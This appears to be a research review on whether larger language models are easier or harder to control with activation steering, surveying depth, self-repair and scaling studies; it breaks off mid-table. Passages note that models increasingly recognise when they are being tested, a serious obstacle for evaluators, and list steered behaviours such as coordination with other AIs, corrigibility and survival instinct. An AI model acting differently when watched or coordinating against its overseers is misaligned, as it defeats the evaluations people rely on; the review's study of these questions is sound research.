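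Two studies of other kinds of disturbance also found that, within a model, recovery is worse near the final layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved activations to artificial positions and found that the model recovered best from changes at layers 7, 15 or 23, and much worse from changes at layer 31, just before the end. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduced hardware-style errors and found that early and middle layers partly corrected them, while errors in the final layers passed almost directly to the output. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model needs further layers to correct a disturbance, and deeper models have more layers available.

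But larger models don't absorb every disturbance better, even with more layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) followed the effect of typing errors through the layers. In some models the effect rose early and had faded by the middle of the network, while in others it kept building up towards the output. Within a model family, this late build-up was stronger in larger models. This isn't a direct test of steering, because a typing error changes the input, and a model may have good reason to treat a different input differently.

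### Self-repair

Researchers first noticed a different kind of resistance when they removed parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, and measured how much every other layer contributed to the score of the expected word. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the likeliest word, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing a contribution of 1 point would lower the final score by about 0.3.

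Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they disabled single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, which makes any trend with size hard to establish. They also found that part of the repair comes from normalisation, without another component compensating. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up what is left. By their rough estimate, this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. An added vector usually lengthens the stream, so normalisation scales it down.

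One of their experiments comes closer to steering. In GPT-2 Medium, they tripled a head's output and added it to the stream that the same head reads. That head then contributed less, but other heads contributed more when given their own output, so models don't always counteract a signal they already contain.

A later study argues that "repair" is the wrong description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the true-or-false signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to its reverse (λ = −1), and measured the contribution of later components. It followed a straight line:

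contribution = own + γλ

Suppose a later component has an own value of 1 and a γ of −2. It contributes −1 normally (λ = 1), +1 when the signal is gone (λ = 0) and +3 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). The component counteracts the signal by the same rule at every value of λ. A researcher who compares only λ = 1 with λ = 0 sees it switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, and could conclude that it started compensating only once the signal was removed.

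Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found a reliable slope in 68, of which 52 worked against the signal and 16 reinforced it. They had chosen components that write words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, well below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, though the two groups measured it differently.

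If the straight line also holds for steering, counterweights reduce the effect of every added vector by the same fraction. The experimenter would need a larger α, but there would be no threshold to cross. However, the line only holds between the normal signal and its full reversal. When Ahmad and colleagues went as far as λ = −7, the response levelled off, so a large enough vector could exceed what the counterweights can offset. All four models are about the same size, so we can't tell from this study whether deeper models have stronger counterweights. The study also covers only changes within a single pass through the network, not a model correcting itself partway through a written answer.

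### What do deep models do with their extra layers?

Everything so far depends on whether the extra layers of a deep model perform new computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's contribution, relative to the stream, drops sharply around the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Around the same point, layers switch from partly erasing what is in the stream to strengthening it. The later layers still affect the prediction of the next word, but they mostly adjust its probabilities and make little use of one another's results. Most of these measurements used only ten maths problems.

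They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has 28. Each layer's best match was usually the layer at the same relative depth in the other model. The larger model thus seems to spread similar processing over more layers, with each layer doing less of it.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended the comparison to four sizes of Qwen2.5 and located the point where layers change from erasing to strengthening. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models. Its last column is calculated from the maths result.

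| Model | Layers | Turning point, maths problems | Turning point, common-sense questions | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 75% of depth | 61% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 75% | 64% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 69% | 58% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 73% | 69% | 17 |

The turning point stays at roughly the same relative depth, so larger models have more layers before and after it. Two other measures, based on when the model's prediction settles, put the turning point later, and slightly later still in larger models. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are simple and somewhat unstable.

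Later work mostly supports this account. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found from the models' activations that most layers don't build increasingly abstract concepts from the results of earlier layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested five model families with 120 million to 14 billion parameters on a reasoning task, and found that some larger models needed fewer layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes earlier research on a "curse of depth", in which the deep layers of many transformers pass their input on almost unchanged. In those layers, J in the steering formula is close to zero, so the vector also passes through largely unchanged.

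If a deeper model takes proportionally smaller steps, extra depth makes little difference. A vector that gains 10% at each of 19 layers grows to 6.1 times its original size. With gains of about 4% at each of 48 layers, it grows to 6.4 times its original size, instead of the 97 times in the earlier calculation. Smaller steps also remove most of the extra dilution.

These studies mostly measured how layers treat normal activations, so a layer that contributes little on average might still react strongly to an activation altered by steering. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) cites research in which later layers shifted predictions towards the kind of generic wording that post-training favours. Such layers could counteract a vector that steers an assistant away from its usual manner.

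### Threshold, dilution or amplification?

Depth could affect steering in three ways, and each should produce a different pattern of changes in the model's activations. An experimenter could look for these patterns by running the same prompt with and without the vector, recording the difference in activations at every later layer, and repeating this at several vector strengths.

| | Difference relative to the stream, layer by layer | Effect of doubling a small α |
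|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Shrinks as the stream grows | Roughly doubles the output change |
| Amplification | Grows | Roughly doubles the output change |
| Threshold | Shrinks after a small push, grows after a large one | Little change until α passes a critical value |

The change in output should be measured in log-odds rather than probability. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, no layers come after the steering point, yet the target concept's probability still follows an S-shaped curve. The log-odds between any two words change linearly with the steering strength α. If the log-odds instead stayed flat and then jumped, that would suggest the later layers cause the pattern. Janiak and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the final activation before softmax.

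An experimenter could compare dilution and amplification between models by adapting a measure from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). The measure is the change in the token scores after adding random vectors with 1% of the stream's length, divided by the length of the added vector. Adding the steering vector instead, and dividing by its relative strength rather than its length, would show whether the same relative push has more or less effect in a deeper model.

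The best-supported account so far is that an added vector has little effect until it passes a threshold. The flat regions, where the effect barely changes, become more pronounced with more layers in between, and the jumps are steeper in larger models. The case for extra dilution is weaker because deep models seem to take smaller steps, and the evidence for amplification comes mostly from disturbances other than steering vectors. If the threshold account is right, larger models should respond less than small ones to weak steering and as much or more to strong steering. The Qwen2.5 family would allow a fairly clean test of whether depth is responsible. Its 1.5B and 7B models have the same number of layers, so depth could not explain a difference between their response curves. If the curves changed only at 14B and 32B, depth would be the likelier cause.

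## Which experiments find that larger models are easier to steer?

The best-known claim that larger models are easier to steer comes from a study that Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) quotes their observation that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They steered models towards 512 concepts, about ten times as many as Bas and Novak did. Their method is more elaborate than CAA and avoids some of the difficulties that extra depth should cause.

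### How the method finds a steering vector

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) describes the procedure and then improves on it. The researchers start with 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction to act out the concept, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. At every layer, the researchers record the activation at one token near the end of the prompt. They label it 1 if the prompt had the instruction and 0 if not.

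An algorithm called a recursive feature machine then learns to predict the label from the activation. It uses kernel regression, which bases each prediction on how close the new activation x is to each training activation xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · exp(−distance(x, xᵢ) / b)

The weights wᵢ are fitted to the labels, and b sets how quickly a training example loses influence with distance. The distance itself depends on a matrix G:

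distance(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀ G (x − z))

At the start, G is the identity matrix and every direction counts equally. After fitting the weights, the algorithm computes the gradient ∇f at each training activation, which is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then replaces G with the average gradient outer product:

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the gradients at two training examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their outer products are the matrices with rows (9, 3), (3, 1) and (9, −3), (−3, 1), which average to the matrix with rows (9, 0), (0, 1). When the algorithm measures distance with this new G, a difference of 1 in the first entry counts as 3, while a difference of 1 in the second still counts as 1. The next fit therefore relies more on the first entry.

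After several rounds, the steering vector for that layer is the top eigenvector of G, the direction that G stretches most. In the example it is (1, 0). Reversing an eigenvector gives another eigenvector, so the researchers choose the sign that makes activations with the instruction score higher.

According to UC San Diego, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples.

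### Steering at nearly every layer

CAA usually adds a vector at one layer. This method adds a separate vector at every layer except the first, where the researchers found the steering strength hard to tune. That makes 31 additions in Llama 3.1 8B and 79 in a 70B model.

The strengths look smaller in the larger model, but that doesn't mean larger models are more sensitive, because the total addition also depends on how many vectors are added and how closely their directions align. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who reused the *Science* study's settings for one set of experiments, list strengths of 0.55 to 0.8 for the 8B model and 0.40 to 0.45 for the 70B models. If all the vectors had length 1 and pointed the same way, the additions at the top of each range would total 31 × 0.8 ≈ 25 in the 8B model and 79 × 0.45 ≈ 36 in a 70B model. If they were all at right angles to each other, the totals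 would be about 4.5 and 4.0. The real vectors are probably somewhere between these two cases.

Adding steering vectors at several layers also offsets dilution, because later layers receive their own vectors. A deep model can therefore score high even if a vector added at only one layer would fade.

### What the 512 concepts measure

The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each. MIT News gives examples: fears (marriage, insects, buttons), experts (a medievalist, a social influencer), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), favourite places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson). Almost all of them are roles a chat model can play when asked. They are quite different from refusal or sycophancy, which post-training shapes directly.

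To score a concept, the experimenter asks the steered model five questions, such as what the scariest thing in the world is, and GPT-4o judges whether each answer fits the concept. The experimenter repeats each question at several steering strengths and keeps the best result. The concept's score is the fraction of the five questions the model passes, and the model's overall score is the average across concepts. A model could therefore score 50% by passing about half the questions for every concept, although papers describe that score as steering half the concepts.

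Keeping the best result makes the test lenient. If a model had a 10% chance of passing at each strength, and the attempts were independent, it would pass at least once 47% of the time with six strengths and 65% of the time with ten. Neighbouring strengths give similar answers, so the real inflation should be smaller. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the 8B model a wider set of strengths without changing how they found the vectors, and the average score hardly changed.

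The procedure also allows a different strength for each question, and the example prompts ask for answers of 20 words or less. A high score therefore means that some strength produces a short, fitting answer. The score measures the largest change that steering can cause. It is weak evidence of how much steering at a fixed strength changes the answers, or of whether the model could write a coherent page under the same steering.

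### Three models and one trend

The *Science* study compares three Llama models, and the larger ones are also newer and generally better. With 512 concepts, each model's average is precise to about two percentage points. But with only three models, the averages would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six, even if size, age and quality had no effect.

Davarmanesh and colleagues reused that study's strengths for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The evidence for "newer and larger" is therefore one comparison by size, between the two 3.1 models, and one by age, between the two 70B models.

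Model quality could produce the trend in two ways. The instruction that creates the training examples only works if the model follows it, so a model that is better at playing a frightened groom should give cleaner activations and a better vector. A better model has also learned more about Kuala Lumpur and about what medievalists do, so its steered answers can be specific enough to pass the judge's evaluation.

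Testing each model with an ordinary role-play prompt would help separate these explanations. Suppose a small model passes 60% of the questions when steered and 75% when prompted, while a large one passes 72% and 90%. The large model has the higher steering score, but steering achieves 80% of the prompted score in both. The large model would then be better at the task without being any easier to steer.

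Newer models are not always easier to steer. *Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes steering Llama models on moral questions by adjusting the ten most relevant features for concepts such as fairness and empathy, at strengths from −0.5 to 0.5. Llama 3.3 was much harder to steer than Llama 3.1. Its answers were also more confident, which may explain part of the difference, because the same shift in log-odds changes the probability of a confident answer less. The *Science* study used a different task and method, so both results can be right. For example, newer models may be easier to steer into a role but harder to steer away from a moral judgement.

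### The token that hid hundreds of concepts

The follow-up gives a stronger reason for caution. Llama's chat format ends every prompt with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* study always took the activation at the closing marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with the other tokens and found that the choice of token greatly changed the results.

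Their own method chooses a token separately at each layer. Testing every combination of four candidate tokens across 32 layers would take 4³², or about 18 billion billion, tests, so they choose the token that attends most to the instruction at each layer. This makes sense because attention carries the concept from the instruction to the end of the prompt, and a token that hardly attends to the instruction can't receive much of the concept directly.

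Davarmanesh and colleagues then replace the usual labels, which treat every prompt with the instruction as an equally good example. A fear of snakes matters a great deal to a question about one's greatest fear but hardly at all to one about the colour of the sky. Each prompt with the instruction therefore gets a "soft label", which is the amount of attention from its chosen token to the instruction. Prompts without the instruction keep the label 0.

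The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The first three columns use labels of 0 and 1.

| Concept class | Closing marker | Opening marker | Token chosen by attention | Same, with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 74.5% | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| Places | 20.0% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 46.4% | 62.7% | 93.6% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 36.3% | 78.6% | 96.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
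| Average | 49.3% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The average almost doubled without any change to the model. No single token suits every class, since the opening marker is much better for fears and places but much worse for moods. Picking the better of the two markers for each class after seeing the results would give an average of 73.5%, and choosing a token at each layer adds only about five points. The main advantage of choosing at each layer is that it doesn't require seeing the results first.

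The choice of token also affects the score more than the choice of algorithm. With the closing marker, the recursive feature machine scored 49.3% and a simple difference between averages, much like CAA, scored 42.1%. With tokens chosen by attention, they scored 78.2% and 74.4%.

Many of the earlier failures were near misses. When steered towards a fear of bacteria using the closing marker, the model described the terror of an endless nightmare. With the better tokens, it mentioned tapeworms in contaminated water. When steered towards being a number theorist using the activation at "assistant", it produced a question about black holes, while the improved vector led to one about the Riemann zeta function. In these cases the weaker vectors seem to have captured the general idea, such as being afraid or being a scientist, but missed the particular object or field.

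An experimenter who stopped at the closing marker would have concluded that Llama 3.1 8B could hardly be steered towards fears or places. In such a study, "unsteerable" means only that one method failed to find a working vector. The results also don't show that every concept is steerable. Each concept on this benchmark comes with an instruction that tells the model how to act, and steering probably can't supply knowledge of a place missing from the model's training data.

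### The larger models under the better method

Davarmanesh and colleagues also tested the two 70B models, with the original 400 training prompts and with 1,200.

| Model | 0-or-1 labels, 400 prompts | Soft labels, 400 prompts | 0-or-1 labels, 1,200 prompts | Soft labels, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
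| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 85.9% |

These scores don't reproduce the trend in the *Science* study. With labels of 0 and 1, Llama 3.1 70B scores about five points higher than the 8B model, but the newer Llama 3.3 70B scores lower than both. With soft labels and 400 prompts, the 8B model scores 12 points higher than Llama 3.3 70B and 22 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B. Even with three times as many prompts, the best score for either 70B model is nine points below the best score for the 8B model.

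The choice of method can easily create an apparent trend with size. On fears, Llama 3.1 70B scored 56.6% with 0-or-1 labels. The 8B model scored 10.3% at the closing marker and 72.7% under attention-guided selection, so the larger model appears much easier to steer if compared with the first score and harder if compared with the second. The closing marker may have suited the larger models better than the 8B model, in which case the *Science* study would have measured how well one token worked in each model. Running all three models with every token would settle this.

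These results don't establish that larger models are harder to steer, either. A vector in a 70B model has 8,192 entries, twice as many as in the 8B model, so 400 prompts give less information about each entry. With soft labels, tripling the number of prompts helped, as expected, raising Llama 3.1 70B's score by about 12 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by three. With 0-or-1 labels, it made little difference to Llama 3.1 70B and slightly lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score. The researchers also rescaled the activations in the experiment on larger training sets, so the 70B and 8B results may not be exactly comparable.

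The location of the concepts also seems to change with model size. Davarmanesh and colleagues ranked layers by how often the chosen token attended to the instruction more than chance would explain. In the 8B model, the high-ranking layers ran from about the 5th to the 20th. In the larger models, only a small subset of layers ranked high, mostly early ones in Llama 3.3 70B and late ones in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. For places and personas, the 70B model had a second high-ranking group between layers 65 and 75.

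On 25 concepts, the 8B model did best when every layer was steered, while the 70B model did best with about 70 layers and almost as well with half of them. An experimenter who steered with a single vector at the middle of the small model, then did the same in a large one, could therefore miss the layers that matter. The middle could be too early in one of the Llama and Qwen families and too late in the other.

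### A cleaner comparison at smaller sizes

Comparing Pythia models avoids some of these problems. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* tested five of them, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 23 families of concepts, each with a one-token target. As model size increased, the number of steerable families rose from 5 to 9, and the average increase in the target's probability grew by a factor of about 3.4.

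Both measures level off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and nearly every model in the disputes over size has at least 6.9 billion. A small Pythia model may also respond weakly because it doesn't know the concept well, which would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that rare features appear only with sufficient width. If so, extra size would strengthen the response less once a model knows the common concepts.

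The count of steerable families is also indirect, because a family counts if a predictor of steering success passes a threshold, whether or not steering then works. Across several models, the predictor's rank correlation with the measured effect is between 0.86 and 0.91, but the correlation weakens in the smaller models when families that score close to zero are excluded. The 3.4-fold rise is measured directly, but in probabilities. Wu and colleagues saw a similar rise in Qwen3 that was no longer significant when they used a better scoring method, so the Pythia result needs the same check.

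Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a related trend in models the company trained to be interpretable from the start. As training compute increased a thousandfold, the models' representations became more disentangled and closer to concepts that people recognise. This supports the idea that larger models can have cleaner directions, at least when training encourages them. Models trained in the ordinary way may not show the same trend.

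### Do larger models suffer less damage?

A larger model could also be easier to steer because it stays coherent at steering strengths that would make a smaller one incoherent. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were more resistant to the loss of quality that steering causes. The argument from width implies the same. Ong and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 12B stayed coherent at higher relative strengths than Gemma 3 4B.

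Steering seems to reduce coherence even in a model with 70 billion parameters. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared an automatic feature-steering tool with prompting on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using 10 goals and 30 prompts for each. Steering alone lowered the judged coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the target behaviour than plain instructions did. The 0.6-point drop is an average over both models, so it doesn't show which one lost more coherence.

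The strengths that Davarmanesh and colleagues chose give a rough indication in the other direction. They generally set the lowest strength where the answer first changed and the highest where the text became incomplete or incoherent. The ratio between the two is then a crude measure of the usable steering range. These are the values for soft labels:

| Model | Lowest strength | Highest strength | Ratio |
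|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15 | 21 | 1.4 |

In both families, the larger models have the narrower range. The researchers picked these values by hand for another purpose, so the differences may mean little. But they would fit the steeper jumps that Janiak and colleagues saw in larger models. If the output changes suddenly once the push is strong enough, the range between too weak and too strong is smaller.

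The two kinds of result may not conflict. Ong and colleagues measured the highest strength that left the text coherent, while the ratio also depends on the lowest strength that has any effect. A large model could stay coherent under stronger steering but also need stronger steering before it responds, so its usable range would be no wider. To test this, experimenters would have to measure both limits for each model, in relative strength and with the same test of coherence.

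### Steering in very large models

Several demonstrations show that activation steering still works in large models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. When they strengthened the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the subject. The public could talk to this version for a day. Anthropic hasn't said how many parameters the model has.

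*The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows that steering can also change character in open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Steering away from that persona made the models more likely to take on other identities. Such a broad change in manner is a harder target than a single topic, such as a bridge.

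Neither demonstration establishes a trend with model size. That would require trying the same thing on smaller models, with equal effort spent on finding the vector, and counting the failures. The Golden Gate feature was chosen from a very large dictionary, so its success is little evidence of how often a randomly chosen feature would work. The demonstration also doesn't show that size mattered, because the same dictionary method might make a smaller Claude model just as fixated on the bridge.

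The most useful missing comparisons involve closed models, where they are also hardest to make. According to UC San Diego, the *Science* team couldn't test closed models such as Claude, and the developers who have access to those models' activations have little reason to repeat every experiment on their smaller models. Among open models, Llama 3.1 comes in 8B, 70B and 405B versions. Adding the 405B version to the 512-concept benchmark, with the tokens and strengths chosen separately for each model, would allow a comparison of three sizes from one release, without the difference in age that complicates the *Science* result.

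## Which experiments find that larger models are harder to steer?

The main study to find that larger models are harder to steer is *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, a short workshop paper by Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025). They applied CAA to the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 chat models and found that its effect diminished as model size increased. Wu and colleagues call it the only earlier systematic comparison across model sizes. Smaller tests on Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also suggest that steering gets harder with size.

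### CAA on three sizes of Llama 2

Ali and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that pair a harmful request with two answers, one that refuses and one that complies. For each layer, they computed a CAA vector and rescaled it to the typical length of the differences between examples. They then added or subtracted the vector at every token, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the refusing answer changed. A model's peak effect is the largest change that any single layer produced.

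The best layer was about 40% of the way through each model. To describe how the peak effect y depends on the number of parameters x, in billions, Ali and colleagues fitted an exponential curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The last column of the table gives the curve's values, and the best layers follow from the 40% figure.

| Model | Layers | Best layer | Layers after it | Peak effect on the fitted curve |
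|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13 | 19 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 32 | 48 | 0.08 |

About 92% of the fall happens between 7B and 13B. From 13B to 70B, the parameter count grows more than fivefold, but the effect drops by only one percentage point. By 20B parameters the exponential term is below 0.001, so the curve, taken at face value, predicts that 20B, 70B and 405B models are equally steerable.

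The curve adds little to the three measurements, because an exponential with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and then level off, and there is no fourth model to test it on. For models below about 2.3 billion parameters, it also gives a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results probably didn't cause the drop. The 70B model has 80 layers to choose from and the 7B model has 32, so the larger model had more chances to get a high result by luck.

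One result in the paper favours larger models. In the 7B model, the best layer for steering towards refusal was two layers away from the best layer for steering against it. The gap was one layer in the 13B model and zero in the 70B model. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may separate features more distinctly, which would allow more precise steering. But a gap of one or two layers could easily be due to chance.

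### Does more computation drown out the vector?

Ali and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because larger models "drown out" the steering vector with the computation that follows it. They compare the vector to a single thought, which affects a person's conclusion less the longer that person thinks. They did not test this explanation.

By a rough calculation, the reported effects don't fit the idea that each later layer removes a fixed share of the steering effect. The 13B model has five more layers after the steering point than the 7B model, and its effect is 56% smaller, so each layer would have to remove about 15%. The 70B model has another 24 later layers, which should cut the effect to less than 0.002, but the fitted value is 0.08, more than 40 times higher. Explanations based on parameter count, which less than doubles from 7B to 13B, or on dilution by a growing residual stream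 also fit poorly, because both predict that most of the loss should come between 13B and 70B.

The position of the best layer is weaker evidence against the hypothesis. If later computation were the main obstacle, adding the vector closer to the output should have helped the 70B model most, but its best layer stayed at 40% of the depth. However, it might have stayed there because the model has fewer layers in which to act on a vector added later.

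Raising the strength would be a more direct test. If the response were proportional to α, the 13B model would need about 2.3 times the strength to match the 7B model. Ali and colleagues measured the change at one strength and did not measure the largest change either model would allow. They leave larger vectors and steering at several layers to future work. A smaller change at one modest strength would also fit the threshold account of depth.

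Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the differences between examples rather than to the length of the residual stream, so their single steering strength may have been relatively stronger in some models than in others. The decline could therefore be one of the false declines that Wu and colleagues warn about.

Refusal is also hard to compare across model sizes. At all three sizes, steering reduced refusal more than it increased it. Ali and colleagues think this is because post-training had already brought the chat models close to maximum refusal, leaving little room for an increase, and they say that testing this would take a fuller set of behaviours. If the larger models started closer to the maximum, the same steering would change their probabilities less. Meta also post-trained the 70B model differently.

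### The earlier results for 7B and 13B

The original CAA paper covers seven behaviours in the two smaller models. Panickssery and colleagues steered both models at layer 13 with the same multipliers, so the results can be compared, although they did not set out to measure a trend with size. The table shows how far the average probability of each behaviour moved between α = −1 and α = 1.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
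|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Corrigibility | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Hallucination | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Myopic reward | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Sycophancy | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The steering effect is smaller in the 13B model for six behaviours and unchanged for survival instinct. It shrinks by about 40% on average, and the drop is larger for coordination and corrigibility than for refusal.

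A ceiling effect doesn't explain these numbers well, because the two models had similar probabilities of refusing without steering, 0.74 for the 7B model and 0.78 for the 13B model. In log-odds, the effect of steering on refusal falls from about 2.4 in the 7B model to 1.6 in the 13B model, roughly the same proportional drop as in the raw probabilities.

The choice of layer may explain part of the drop. The 13B model was steered at layer 13, which worked best for the 7B model, but the 13B model usually did best at layer 14 or 15. Nobody had adjusted the steering strength for the 13B model either. Panickssery and colleagues also warn that they found the best layer with a constant multiplier, although different layers may need different strengths.

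Ali and colleagues followed this paper's method on the same two models, so the sharp drop they found between 7B and 13B largely repeats the earlier result. Their new evidence comes from the 70B model, which shows almost no further decline. The 7B and 13B models had much the same training, so comparing them is a fairly good way to isolate the effect of size, but a peculiarity of either model would look just like an effect of size.

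### Steering Gemma 3 towards a false answer

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, tests whether steering can make models of different sizes give a wrong answer to a factual question, a harder task than choosing between two printed answers. The motivation is practical, since developers sometimes use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is in a test. The author considers this a similar task because the model has to act on something false.

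The main question was "What type of bird is a caracara?", and the correct answer is a falcon. The author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, build a steering vector from the sentences "The caracara is a(n) owl" and "The caracara is a(n) hawk" by taking the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk". Claude added this vector to the Gemma 3 models at a range of strengths and counted the answers that contained "owl". At each strength, it also gave the model five simple Python problems. The usable steering range runs from the strength at which the wrong answer appears to the strength at which the coding score collapses.

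The range narrowed as the models grew, and the larger models had no usable range because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The range also narrowed with size when the author tested the three smallest models on two more questions, one about geography (Sydney against Canberra) and one about planets (Venus against Mercury).

This design avoids one weakness of the Llama 2 study. The units of α don't affect whether a model gives the wrong answer before it breaks down, so mismatched strengths can't explain why the largest models broke down first. The units do affect the width of the range, however, so the narrowing among the smaller models is less certain.

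The measurements are crude in other ways. The coding test has five problems worth 20 points each, and a model that can solve 90% of such problems will get all five right only 59% of the time. An answer that says a caracara is not an owl still counts as a success. The bird vector subtracts "hawk" but not "falcon", the correct answer.

A more basic problem is that the small models may have given the correct answer a lower probability before steering. In an invented example, the log-odds of "falcon" over "owl" are 2 in a small model, a probability of 88% if those are the only options, and 8 in a large model. A vector that shifts both by 4 towards "owl" makes the small model give the wrong answer 88% of the time, while the large model still answers "falcon" 98% of the time. The vector shifted both models equally, but the large model started with higher log-odds for the correct answer, as a model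 that has learned more about birds will. This would make larger models harder to steer away from facts without making them harder to steer towards a persona or a tone.

Ong and colleagues' results support that reading, since their larger Gemma 3 model tolerated stronger steering. If the same is true for this vector, the usable range narrowed because the strength needed to change the answer rose faster than the strength the model could tolerate.

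### The replies, and what the author concedes

In the comments under the post, the author offers a similar explanation: larger models probably have stronger circuits for recalling facts, spread over more layers and with more redundancy, which makes them hard to override with a single vector. One commenter attributes the resistance to self-repair instead. Another suggests that Google's safety training might have blocked simple steering in the Gemma models. The author thinks Google is unlikely to have done this deliberately, since it releases Gemma partly for this kind of research, but doesn't rule out that it happened by accident.

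Some commenters object to the method. One argues that larger models may have more complex, curved representations, so that a push in a straight line takes the activations outside their normal region sooner. On this view, the vectors are at fault, and better ones could work as well on larger models as on smaller ones. The work on 512 concepts supports the case for better vectors, and the caracara vector comes from just one pair of sentences. Another commenter recommends steering at more layers and asking more varied questions.

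The author says the post was meant to flag a possible problem and that better methods deserve a more rigorous test. Steering worked worse than expected even in the small models, which the author attributes mostly to the difficulty of producing one specific falsehood, and possibly to a lack of skill at steering. The author also concedes that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a vague inference, such as whether the conversation is a test. The author still worries because the same method worked less well as the models grew. If steering works only as long as researchers keep inventing better methods, developers can't treat it as a solved problem.

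There is less evidence for the prediction that steering will stop working soon. The author notes that models' ability to recognize tests was first seen in Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and had become a serious obstacle for outside evaluators by February 2026. The author suggests that resistance to steering could develop as fast, but this is an analogy between two different abilities, and the Gemma test provides no evidence about change over time.

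By contrast, the developer of a steering method called AntiPaSTO commented that they had tried it on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters without seeing a clear limit. The results in the paper, *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), are more complicated. The method trains a small add-on that rotates and rescales the directions inside a model's weight matrices. This changes how each layer processes its input, without adding a vector to the stream. Clark trains it on sentences that contain "honest" or "dishonest" and tests it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The score rewards answers that flip in the intended direction and penalises flips on unrelated questions, such as a favourite colour.

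| Model | Score | Settings |
|---|---|---|
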